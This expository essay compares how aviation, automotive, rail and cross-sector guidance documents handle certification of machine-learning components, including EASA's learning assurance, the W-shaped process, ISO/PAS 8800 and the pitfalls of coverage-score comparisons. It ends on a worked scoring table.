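# Comparing certification guidance for machine learning across aviation, automotive and other safety-critical fields

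## What certification asks of machine learning

Certification is the process by which a manufacturer shows, usually to a public authority, that a product meets the safety rules of its field. Aircraft, trains and cars all go through some version of it, and over several decades each field has developed standards for the software in its products. Engineers wrote those standards for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, engineers instead choose a general mathematical form, often a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Aviation guidance has so far concentrated on the most manageable case, offline supervised learning, in which people label the examples beforehand and the weights stay fixed once the product enters service.

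### Rules, objectives and means of compliance

In Europe, a camera system that finds the runway during an approach to landing falls under CS 25.1309, a paragraph in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifications for large aeroplanes. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises this paragraph and its neighbour, CS 25.1301, roughly as follows: an avionic system should do its intended job safely in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. A rule of this kind sets a requirement for the product without mentioning cameras or neural networks, or explaining how to check that the product meets the requirement.

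An objective is narrower and states a result the developer has to show. One example is Objective CO-04 in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 2024 paper on systems that assist people or share tasks with them. Under CO-04, the developer defines and documents how, and in which conditions, people will operate the system.

A means of compliance is a way to show that this result has been achieved. For CO-04, EASA suggests a written concept of operations that includes scenarios from the user's perspective, the division of tasks between user and machine, the operating limits and any known risks. The developer of the runway camera might write that the system serves daytime approaches to paved runways within a stated range of visibility, and that the pilot takes over when low sun blinds the camera. An assessor can judge whether that document is adequate, which would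 not be possible with CS 25.1309 alone.

Documents do not always use "objective" and "rule" in the same way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and rail industries, puts CS 25.1309 under the heading of "high-level airworthiness objectives". Because one document can call an objective what another calls a rule, anyone comparing them has to classify each sentence by its function rather than its label.

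The layers also differ in legal force. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* sets out the European tiers. The Basic Regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council adopt, and the Commission's implementing rules bind everyone they cover. EASA itself adopts the tier below, which consists of certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The specifications are not binding by themselves, but EASA uses them to establish the certification basis, the set of requirements for a particular project. Acceptable means of compliance are optional, but a developer who follows them enjoys a presumption of compliance, so the authority must recognise that developer as complying with the law. A developer who takes another route has to demonstrate compliance independently.

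EASA recognises the industry's software standard DO-178C (ED-12C in its European edition) through a document called AMC 20-115D, so developers of ordinary software who follow the standard have an accepted way to meet the software side of the rule. EASA considers CS 25.1309 valid for systems with trained models too, provided that the missing means of compliance and standards are developed. Vidot and colleagues likewise expect no change to the regulation as long as learning stays offline. In the meantime, EASA offers "anticipated" means of compliance, a weaker term than "acceptable", and plans to apply them to the first projects through special conditions and project-specific review items.

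### Approval of aircraft, cars and trains

An authority must approve an aircraft before it enters service. The maker of a large aeroplane first works out how severe the loss of each of the aircraft's functions would be. That severity determines how much redundancy the system needs and how rigorous its development must be. Industry standards cover each stage: ARP4754A for system development, ARP4761 for safety assessment, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. When the standards don't cover a technology, the authority can decide case by case what evidence to accept. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The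 FAA recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", which has real force for the function it covers but gives the next applicant at most a precedent.

By law, a new car model must conform to a set of national and international norms before the maker may put it on the market, a step known as type approval. Much of the detailed work on software safety happens outside type approval, under standards that makers adopt voluntarily, "at least for the commercial advantages", as Delseny and colleagues put it. The main one is ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from faults in electronics and software and, much like the aviation standards, relies on requirements, traceability and tests.

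A trained model can be hazardous even when nothing has malfunctioned. A camera can work exactly as built and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF); it was still a preliminary specification when Delseny and colleagues described it. Developers who use it classify driving scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown, then try to reduce the unsafe ones, both known and unknown. In one worked example, on automatic emergency braking, the developer estimates from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, requires the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and derives the number of kilometres of driving data needed at each speed limit. Delseny and colleagues see the limits of machine learning as a typical case for this standard, since the standard allows performance gaps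 and gives developers a way to manage them.

*State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, describes how trains get the authorisation they need in Europe. The applicant goes to the EU's railway agency and demonstrates compliance with the essential requirements of Directive 2016/797. Regulation 2018/545 also requires a proof of safety and evidence of a risk management process under Regulation 402/2013, which sets a "common safety method" for the whole sector. Under that method, the applicant can justify a risk in three ways: compliance with a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in use, or an explicit risk analysis. A trained model that replaces a driver's eyes has no obvious code of practice and no close predecessor, so the applicant will probably have to rely mostly on explicit analysis.

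Rail standards carry more regulatory weight than automotive ones. Assessors verify safety against EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, and an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before the application goes forward. European law also mandates technical specifications for interoperability, some of which cite standards by name. If a product does not meet these specifications, its maker can list the discrepancies and ask the European Commission to accept an "innovative solution". The maker cannot use the solution if the Commission refuses. If it agrees, the new specification and its evaluation method are added to the next revision. Delseny and colleagues found that EN 50128 recognised artificial intelligence for tasks such as fault prediction, but only at the lowest integrity level.

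"The standard requires" therefore means different things in the three fields. A car maker that departs from ISO 26262 has departed from good practice, while an aircraft maker that departs from DO-178C loses the presumption of compliance and must prove compliance another way.

### How conventional software assurance works

Nobody can test a large program on every possible input, so assurance rests on a disciplined development process, on the reasoning that a careful process with many cross-checks leaves few errors. In aviation, engineers start with the functions of the whole aircraft and break them down into requirements for systems, then for subsystems, and finally for single pieces of software or hardware, called items.

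Suppose a software item has the requirement "Warn the pilot when fuel falls below 500 kilograms." A programmer writes a few lines that compare the fuel reading with 500 and switch on a light. Engineers then record links between the requirement and those lines in both directions. The links from requirements to code show that every requirement has been implemented, and the links back show that every line of code is there because of a requirement. A line with no link to a requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody asked for.

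Testers also work from the requirement. They feed in 499, 500 and 501 kilograms and check the light. To judge whether such tests suffice, they measure structural coverage, the share of the program's elements, such as statements and branches, that ran during the tests. If the tests for all requirements leave a branch untouched, the developer has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may be one that should not exist.

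The measure works because different behaviour in a hand-written program usually comes from different code. A hidden function needs its own lines, which show up as a gap in the links or the coverage.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

The first difficulty is writing complete requirements. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway. No text or model can list every way it may look through every sensor, in all weather and lighting. Developers instead collect images, perhaps millions, and hope these will complete the specification. But if the images are the specification, no collection of images can be wrong. A set without wet runways merely specifies a system that does not handle wet runways. Engineers therefore need some statement of intent outside the data to check the data against.

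Next comes the link from requirement to code. One layer of a neural network computes

y = σ(Wx + b),

where x is the input, W and b are numbers that training has set, and σ is a simple fixed function. The program that carries out this formula is short, and an engineer can trace it to a requirement such as "multiply these matrices". But the behaviour that matters for safety sits in W and b. No single weight stands for "runway edge" or "wet surface", and nobody can point to the requirement that justifies a value of 0.37 in place of 0.38. The upward check, which used to expose functions that nobody had asked for, has nothing to hold on to.

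Structural coverage fails here because it depends on different behaviours running different code, and in a network they share the same code. Every input passes through the same multiplications, so any single picture runs every line of the loop and uses every weight. Many networks do contain a branch, because σ sets negative values to zero, but among thousands of units a single picture will normally take both sides of it. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can yield 100% coverage. The developer would still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next picture.

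Without the links and the coverage, the conventional argument against unintended behaviour no longer holds. Mislabelled or one-sided data, or a poor learning process, can introduce such behaviour during training. Moving the model from the training computers to the much smaller computer on board can add further discrepancies.

Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, in contrast to classical software, while Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs of trained models are neither random nor unpredictable and that similar inputs produce consistent responses. The two accounts are compatible if one separates training from use. The choice of examples and the training run introduce randomness, but a model with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same picture on the same hardware. The claim about similar inputs goes further than the evidence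 supports, and Vidot and colleagues count the effect of slight disturbances among the main obstacles to certification. A developer can therefore repeat a test easily but still lacks a reason to believe that the tested pictures represent all the untested ones.

### The Statement of Concerns

In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. On 30 April 2021 it published a document known as the Statement of Concerns. SAE International issued it as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research body, had already raised many of the same problems in its AFE-87 report, but the Statement was the first systematic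 gap analysis from the committees responsible for closing the gap. The joint committee reviewed the current standards for software, hardware and whole systems, in the air and on the ground, assessed whether each was compatible with a typical machine learning development, and outlined what a new standard would need.

The committee later summarized the gap in a slide presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards assume that engineers start from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, but machine learning starts from data. The standards also assume that people produce a design others can read and audit, but a trained model is too complex for people to understand directly. Finally, they assume that engineers can trace source code to functional requirements, but in machine learning the machine produces its own low-level design without such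 a trace.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the Statement concluded that traditional development assurance methods are not sufficient on their own to give adequate confidence. The committee kept the old standards for the system as a whole and for ordinary software and hardware, and placed a new unit, the machine-learning constituent, between the two. This unit consists of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them. Conventional processes apply down to the edge of the unit, and the new standard is to apply inside it.

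The Statement records engineers' consensus about certification texts and contains no experiment measuring how much the gap reduces safety. Its central points, that traceability is lost and structural coverage is uninformative, hardly need one because they follow from how a network computes. The diagnosis has not changed. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the flow-down of requirements may still not fully describe learned behaviour.

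### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

EASA proposes to fill the gap with learning assurance, which it defines as all the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the resulting constituent meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Learning assurance extends the search for errors from requirements and code, which engineers already check under DO-178C, to the data and the training.

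Generalisation is a model's performance on inputs from its intended domain that it did not see in training. Vidot and colleagues express the problem through two quantities: r, the model's error over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute, and r̂, its error on a sample S. Statistical learning theory offers bounds of the form

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The true error lies within ε of the measured error with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The margin ε depends on the model's complexity, the sample size and the chosen δ. Unlike a trace table, which is either complete or incomplete, such a bound requires the assessor to decide how small ε and δ must be.

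Robustness is a model's ability to keep its performance when inputs are disturbed, unusual or adverse. EASA uses the term in two ways. Its definition of learning assurance lists generalisation and robustness side by side, but its glossary treats generalisation as one of two parts of robustness, the other being "robustness in adverse conditions". A count of the documents that address "robustness" can therefore change depending on which usage is applied.

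Both properties require a defined limit on the intended inputs. The operational design domain (ODD) sets this limit by describing the conditions under which a system or model should work. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and reserves "operational design domain" for the machine-learning constituent, which needs a more detailed description. For the runway camera, the operational domain might include daylight approaches in light rain. The ODD would add ranges for factors such as sun angle, image contrast, distance from the threshold and water on the lens. Some ranges depend on others, so the contrast that the system can tolerate at two kilometres may be too low at four.

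The ODD specifies the conditions the function is meant to handle, which the images alone could not establish. Developers use it to decide which images to collect and how to prepare them, and later to monitor whether the inputs in service still fall inside it. If the ODD includes wet runways and no image shows one, an assessor can tell that the data set is wrong. Vidot and colleagues expect difficulty both in describing the domain as thoroughly as the function demands and in then confirming that the collected data represent it correctly and in sufficient quantity.

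## Choosing the guidance documents and reviews to compare

Guidance documents on machine learning often serve different purposes, even though most of them cover training data, robustness and operating conditions. EASA's papers describe what the authority will expect from an applicant, while an audit scheme describes how an inspector should examine a company. Two documents can be compared fairly when one developer could apply both to the same product and an assessor would then examine the same thing under each, whether that is the model, the system around it or the organisation that built it.

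### Kinds of document

The Concept Paper comes from a regulator, EASA, which wrote it to give applicants an early view of its likely expectations. EASA warns that the text is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but can still refer to it in the project documents of a real certification, so the paper has more force than the warning suggests. EASA's draft rules, published as Notices of Proposed Amendment, are closer to law. One of these, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act by proposing what EASA calls "detailed specifications" on the trustworthiness of AI.

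The FAA has published nothing of either kind. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, consists of seven guiding principles, such as working within the existing aviation system and starting with functions of low criticality. The FAA puts its demands into issue papers for individual projects. Anyone who scores the roadmap against a list of EASA-style objectives will therefore find that it covers almost none of them, and may mistake this for evidence that the FAA demands less. Mixing different kinds of document in this way is the most common selection error, and it produces gaps that have nothing to do with safety.

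Committees of manufacturers, authorities and researchers write the industry standards. Aviation has ED-324/ARP6983, the joint committee's planned standard for the machine-learning constituent. Road vehicles have ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document ISO uses when a field needs a text quickly. Within six years, ISO either turns it into a full standard or withdraws it. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers functional safety and AI in any field. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but its classes of AI use matter for grading criticality. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

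Catalogue labels don't reliably show what kind of document they describe. SAE International's online library lists its *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (J3321, 2026) as a "technical standard", but according to its text, it is an information report with no mandatory requirements. Car makers therefore cannot comply with it as they can with ISO 26262.

Research reports analyse problems and suggest ways forward. They include the AFE 87 report and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, usually called the DEEL white paper after the French project that produced it (DEpendable and Explainable Learning). Safety-case methods help a developer build a safety argument or an assessor judge one. AMLAS, from the University of York, does this for a machine learning component, and the American standard UL 4600 does it for a whole autonomous product. The French national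 testing laboratory LNE runs a process audit scheme that certifies how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. A certified company can still build a camera that fails to detect wet runways, so the scheme is comparable with the other documents only on questions of process.

Differences in scope can make a comparison misleading, even between similar texts. The Concept Paper covers model assurance, ethics, information security and how people work with the system. SAE International and EUROCAE leave security and human factors out of the first issue of ED-324, and the committee is preparing separate reports on both. If a reviewer compares the full texts, ED-324 will appear to lack guidance on the pilot's role. A fair comparison uses only the part of the Concept Paper on learning assurance.

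### Status in December 2026

The table gives the latest dated step for each document. DAL C is the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. "Level 3" is EASA's name for advanced automation, in which the person supervises from a distance or takes no part.

| Document | Issuer | Field | Scope | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | EASA | Aviation | Systems that assist people or share tasks with them; mainly supervised learning | Regulator's paper | Final, March 2024 |
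| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | EASA | Aviation | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft regulator's paper | Issued 3 June 2026; consultation ended 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Aviation | General specifications for AI trustworthiness | Draft rule | Issued 10 November 2025; replies to comments pending in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE International | Aviation, including air traffic management | Supervised models that do not learn in service, up to DAL C | Industry standard | Unpublished draft; target end of 2026 |
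| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | ISO | Road vehicles | Safety of AI over its whole lifecycle | Publicly available specification | Published December 2024 |
| J3321 | SAE International | Ground vehicles | Verification and validation during development | Information report | Published March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | ISO and IEC | All | Functional safety and AI | Technical report | Published January 2024 |
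| ISO/IEC 22440 | ISO and IEC | All | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | Technical specification | In preparation in 2025 |
| UL 4600 | UL | Autonomous products, chiefly road vehicles | Safety case for the whole product | Standard for safety cases | Third edition, 2023 |
| AMLAS | University of York | All | Safety case for a machine learning component | Safety-case method | Published 2021 |
| LNE audit scheme | LNE | All | A company's AI processes | Process audit scheme | Published 2021 |
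| DEEL white paper | DEEL project | Aviation, rail, road | Certification challenges | Research white paper | Published 2021 |
| AFE 87 report | AVSI | Aviation | Gaps in existing standards | Research report | Final, May 2020 |

ED-324 needs the most care because it is still a draft, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the joint committee. The page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and lists another committee meeting on 7 December. The target date probably means only "this year". The page also gives 31 December, in 2020, for the Statement of Concerns, which the committee itself dates to 30 April 2021. The target has also slipped before. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. ED-324's companion report on use cases has slipped from the second quarter of 2026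 to mid-2027.

The draft's name has changed too. In 2022 it was numbered AS6983. SAE uses AS for aerospace standards and ARP for recommended practices. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "process standard", the committee's slides from the same month used "guidelines", and the current title uses "considerations". The titles alone don't show whether the objectives also softened. Two articles that cite "ED-324" may well be based on different versions, so a comparison should give the draft number and date. The August 2025 slides, for example, describe Draft 7.

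The rulemaking behind NPA 2025-07 is also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them in September. The NPA sets out only a general framework, which a second proposal is to add to the rules for individual parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* dated that proposal to 2026.

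Another common error is relying on a superseded issue. The Concept Paper's first issue, of December 2021, covered only systems that assist people. Issue 2 added human-AI teaming and a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, but left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for later. Proposed Issue 3 (EASA, 2026) addresses it. A reviewer who read only the first issue would wrongly conclude that European aviation guidance doesn't cover teaming, and one who stopped at Issue 2 would miss the draft guidance on reinforcement learning. The same problem occurs in other fields. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing about ED-324's sources, cite the first edition of UL 4600, from April 2020, which is two editions behind.

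Issue 2 is still the right one to use for most purposes. It is the latest completed issue, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, makes it the basis of the work. Proposed Issue 3 is worth adding for topics that only it covers, with a note that it is a draft.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the breakdown of requirements on the left arm and the matching tests for each level on the right. EASA extends the V into a W because machine learning produces two models that each need their own check. The first is the trained model, which exists on the training computers, and the second is the inference model, which runs on board. Engineers check the trained model at the middle peak of the W.

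The developer of the runway camera first writes a learning assurance plan that explains how the project will meet each objective. Engineers then record what the aircraft needs from the machine-learning constituent, including its performance, its interfaces and its ability to detect inputs from outside the ODD, and set requirements for the data. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning review the ODD for missing parameters or wrong ranges.

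The next stage is data management, in which the developer collects, labels and cleans images, then divides them into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate models, and keeps the test set for later. Engineers check the data against the requirements at every step.

In the stage that EASA calls learning process management, the developer chooses the type of model and the learning algorithm before training starts, and sets acceptable levels for error, stability and robustness. Setting these levels first matters because a developer who picks them after seeing the results can always pass.

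The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights using the training set. The developer measures the model's performance on the validation set, changes the settings and retrains the model until it performs well enough.

Learning process verification forms the middle peak. Engineers run the trained model on the test set for the first time and measure its performance, its stability under small disturbances and its behaviour in adverse conditions such as fog. If the model misses too many wet runways in the camera images, the developer goes back to collect more images or change the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, since the developer has used it to improve the model, and the project may need a new, independent one.

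The second descent is model implementation. Engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts used only in training and convert the model to a format the on-board computer can run. They may also speed up the arithmetic, as long as the model's behaviour doesn't change. If an optimisation does change behaviour, as removing some weights can, the developer has to return to the learning process to verify it. Engineers then build the model into the aircraft's equipment under conventional software and hardware standards.

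In the final phase, engineers run the inference model on the same test set and explain any differences from the trained model's results. They integrate the model with its target computer and sensors, and continue verification up to the whole system.

ED-324 takes a similar approach. Its machine-learning layer has to sit above the conventional item standards because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, engineers can confirm that the on-board model still matches the trained one only when the items run together, not by examining each item separately.

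Despite their similarities, EASA and the committee define the machine-learning constituent differently. EASA defines it as a group of hardware or software items. The committee also allows a constituent to be only part of one item, so a small network inside a larger program could count as a constituent under ED-324 but fit EASA's definition poorly. The word "validation" also has two meanings. In the committee's process, it means confirming that the requirements are right, while a validation data set is used to compare models during training. EASA uses the word in both senses, so a reviewer who searches for it will group unrelated activities together.

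Even the W has two readings. EASA draws a horizontal line across it, with conventional development above and the new learning processes below. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe ED-324's W as two Vs side by side, one for creating the model and one for putting it into the product. Both readings fit the same sequence of work, but readers can't interpret a table that reports what happens "in the first V" unless they know which reading it follows.

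### The lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800

The automotive lifecycle begins with the hazards of the vehicle rather than with the model. For example, if automatic emergency braking uses a camera to detect pedestrians, engineers first analyse the braking function for faults under ISO 26262 and for performance limits under ISO 21448. They derive safety requirements for the vehicle from this analysis and pass some of them to the AI system.

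The next stage turns those into pass-or-fail requirements for the model. For example, "Avoid collisions with pedestrians" becomes a limit on how often the model may overlook a person within a certain distance, in specified light and weather. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "output insufficiency" for a result that fails to meet such a requirement without any fault in the hardware or the program.

Once the requirements are set, developers choose the AI technology and the architecture around it. They may decide that a camera network alone can't meet the limit and add radar, or a simple monitor that rejects implausible outputs. They make this choice early because it determines how well the model itself has to perform.

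The data set has its own lifecycle within the larger one. Developers specify, design, collect and label the data set, verify that it matches its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. They also analyse how flaws in it, such as having few children or people in dark clothing, could lead to a hazard, and maintain it as roads and clothes change.

Developers then train the model and test it, first by itself and later as part of the AI system and the vehicle. They analyze safety alongside the tests. When the model fails to detect a pedestrian, engineers look for the cause, decide whether to change the data, the model or the architecture, and return to an earlier stage.

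Before release, the developer assembles an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk from the AI system is acceptable. After release, the maker monitors the vehicles in service, looks for conditions that the developers failed to foresee, and repeats the relevant stages when it changes the model. Safety management and checks on the software tools continue throughout the lifecycle.

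The W has no separate stage for the period when the model is in service. EASA covers that period through other objectives, on data recording and continuous monitoring, so a reviewer who compares only the two diagrams would wrongly conclude that aviation guidance stops once the model is installed. The W gives more prominence than the other diagram to moving the model from the training computer to the on-board computer, with two stages devoted to it.

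### How earlier reviews chose their material

The DEEL white paper describes how aviation, rail and road transport each approve a product and which conventional standards they rely on. It then examines which properties a trained model would need for approval under these regimes and where current techniques fall short, and identifies seven challenges.

The first challenge is probabilistic assessment. Aviation rules limit how often a dangerous failure may occur per flight hour, and that rate is hard to derive from a model's error rate on a set of pictures. Resilience concerns whether the system can carry on safely after a fault or an unforeseen input. Specifiability concerns whether the requirements can be written down completely, which is difficult when, for example, no text can fully describe a runway. Data quality includes whether the examples represent the intended conditions. The remaining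 challenges are explainability (whether people can understand how the model reached an output), robustness, and verifiability (whether any practical method can show that the model meets its requirements).

The white paper's list of challenges is useful for checking for problems left out of a comparison. It is less useful as a baseline for scoring, because it describes difficulties without specifying what a developer would have to show. Two documents can both "address explainability" even if one only discusses it and the other sets an objective. The white paper also predates the first EASA Concept Paper, so its comparison between fields mostly covers standards for conventional software.

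PRISSMA, a French research programme, is concerned with the approval of automated road transport that relies on AI. Its partners, including LNE, worked on the simulations, track tests and road tests that such an approval would need. For this purpose, procedures and test methods matter more than the internals of a model. Other fields are also of interest because they may have procedures to borrow. Rail is an obvious candidate, since the common safety method that Hussain and colleagues describe already defines which kinds of justification are accepted from an applicant.

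*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) surveys research, standardisation and regulation together within one field. Earlier surveys had concentrated on research, but Ullrich and colleagues argue that the three now develop in parallel and depend on one another. Their survey is useful to readers who want to know which laboratory methods may later be included in a standard. It is poorly suited to counting, because research papers, standards and laws are different kinds of source. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, so a survey from that year can hardly have used the published text.

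A reader therefore can't simply combine these reviews, because the DEEL white paper covers several fields but deals largely with conventional standards, while Ullrich and colleagues cover AI standards only for cars. The 2022 journal article *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* compares machine learning guidance across several fields, but it also presents the lifecycle that later became the core of ED-324, so its comparison is hardly neutral.

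### Documents with a common ancestor

If the AFE 87 report, the DEEL white paper, the Concept Paper, ED-324 and NPA 2025-07 all call for representative training data, reporting that five sources agree would be a weak claim because of the documents' history.

The five documents are closer to stages of one discussion than to five separate opinions. AFE 87 preceded the joint committee's Statement of Concerns, and EUROCAE lists a document editor from AVSI, the institute behind AFE 87. EASA cites the DEEL white paper for data sampling methods and good practice on data quality. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that ED-324 also drew on the DEEL white paper, along with AMLAS and UL 4600. SAE Update (2024) describes a committee meeting at which members presented a mapping between the objectives of ED-324 and those of the proposed second issue of the Concept Paper. EASA supports the committee as a liaison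 and expects to refine its own means of compliance as the standard progresses. The NPA builds on the Concept Paper.

The LNE scheme may not be fully independent of EASA's guidance, though it looks more detached because it covers all industries and comes from a testing laboratory. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the MLEAP research project, lists LNE as a member of the consortium that looked for concrete means of compliance with EASA's learning assurance objectives. LNE published its scheme before MLEAP reported. Where the scheme and EASA's later texts agree, it may be partly because LNE contributed to both.

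An objective can be sound even if several documents took it from the same source. When an authority adopts an idea from a white paper and the idea remains after a ballot with 1,800 comments, many competent people have had the chance to object. That is evidence that the field accepts the objective, but it doesn't show that different groups arrived at it independently. A reviewer can note beside each document which others it draws on, and count a group of related documents once.

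Within a family of related documents, disagreements deserve more attention than agreements. The committee knew EASA's definition of the machine-learning constituent but added a version that fits inside a single item, presumably because some members had products of that kind in mind. For independent support, a reviewer has to look outside the family. ISO/PAS 8800 grew mainly out of the automotive standards for faults and for performance limits, so a match between it and the Concept Paper is stronger evidence than another match within aviation, even if some of the same engineers read both.

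## Measuring how much of a common list each document covers

Once the documents are comparable, a reviewer can score them against a baseline list of objectives. The reviewer goes through the list, decides whether a document covers each objective, and works out the share covered. For a list of n objectives, the coverage score is

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

where cᵢ is 1 if the document covers objective i and 0 if it doesn't. The arithmetic could hardly be simpler. The hard part is deciding which objectives belong on the list and what a document has to contain before it "covers" one.

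### The 2022 comparison

Kaakai, Dmitriev, Adibhatla and colleagues scored seven documents this way in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*. Their baseline was the list of learning assurance objectives that the joint aviation committee was drafting for AS6983, the standard now numbered ED-324/ARP6983.

The seven documents were EASA's Concept Paper (only its first issue existed at the time), the DEEL white paper, the AFE 87 report, AMLAS, the LNE audit scheme, UL 4600 and a research paper called *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the research paper as related to AMLAS. The research paper divides the machine learning lifecycle into data management, model learning, verification and deployment, and considers which properties a model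 should have, such as robustness and interpretability. Only UL 4600 was written mainly for road vehicles, since ISO/PAS 8800 did not appear until 2024.

Kaakai and colleagues examined each document's objectives and the related means of evaluation and compliance. They applied their own coverage criterion and found that only three of the seven documents covered more than 50% of the baseline. The abstract doesn't name the three documents or give the length of the list, so someone who reads only the abstract can't tell how many objectives separated the other four from the 50% line.

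The abstract contains a clue to the counting rule. Kaakai and colleagues planned next to update the AS6983 objectives and improve the means of compliance "to approach a coverage score of 100%". A list compared with itself automatically scores 100%, so if the draft standard had yet to reach that score, the criterion presumably required more than the presence of an objective, and probably also required a usable means of compliance. Under such a rule, a document with clear objectives but no means of compliance would score poorly.

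### Does the baseline favour aviation?

An automotive engineer could object that an aviation committee drafted the list and that its own members scored other people's documents against it. In early 2021 Kaakai, who works for the electronics company Thales, led one of the committee's subgroups, and EUROCAE later listed Kaakai as a chair of the whole group. At least eight of Kaakai's ten coauthors belonged to the core team that designed the committee's machine learning lifecycle.

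This arrangement can distort the scores even when everyone acts in good faith. A document that divides up the work as the committee does will match the list easily, while material on subjects the committee left out adds nothing to the score. Much of UL 4600 deals with the safety case for a whole vehicle, and Chance and colleagues call it "more of a standard of care" than a procedure for certification. A low score for UL 4600 on a list about developing a model would mainly show that it has a different subject.

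The bias can also work the other way, because the committee drew on some of the documents its members scored. If an objective in the baseline came from AMLAS, AMLAS is bound to score a point for it, and that point is little evidence of whether the objective is good.

The best reply to the objection is the method behind the list. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a keynote at a conference on AI safety, explained how the committee planned to derive its objectives from the ways machine learning development can go wrong. The committee would first define a generic development lifecycle and list the faults that could enter at each phase. For each fault, it would work out the worst credible effect on the model. If that effect harmed safety, the committee would set an objective to prevent the fault or detect the resulting error; otherwise, no objective was needed. Finally,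 it would write up the results as guidance.

For the runway camera, one possible fault is that pictures from the same landing end up in both the training set and the test set. The worst credible effect is that the test overstates how well the model handles runways it has never seen. The objective is therefore that the test data are independent of the training data. The same reasoning would lead to the same objective for a car that looks for pedestrians or a train that looks for signals.

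The method does draw on aviation in places. Another of the committee's subgroups set the safety objectives that decide which effects count as harmful, and the committee grades its own objectives by aviation's assurance levels. The method also finds only the faults that somebody thinks of. Gabreau and colleagues wanted the committee to check that the list of faults was complete but did not say how.

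The reply is therefore convincing for the objectives on the list and much weaker for those missing from it. Faults that arise outside model development never reach the first step. For example, a car might stop in a dangerous place after its camera fails, or a manufacturer might ignore reports from vehicles in service. The baseline is a reasonable test of how thoroughly a document treats the development of a supervised model, but a score against it is not a judgment of safety guidance in general.

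Scoring in one direction is also a drawback for a committee that is still drafting, because it shows which of the committee's objectives other documents leave out, but not which of their objectives the committee has missed. To find those, the reviewer has to look in each document for material that has no counterpart on the list.

### Two documents with the same score

A single percentage can mislead even when the list is neutral. Suppose a baseline has 20 objectives, five each for requirements, data, training and verification. Document A is strong on the early stages and document B on the late ones. The reviewer then splits each data objective in two, while both documents stay the same. For example, "the images are correctly labelled and cover the intended conditions" becomes one objective on labels and another on conditions.

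| Stage | Objectives | A covers | B covers | Objectives after the split | A covers | B covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Data | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Training | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Verification | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Score | | 55% | 55% | | 64% | 48% |

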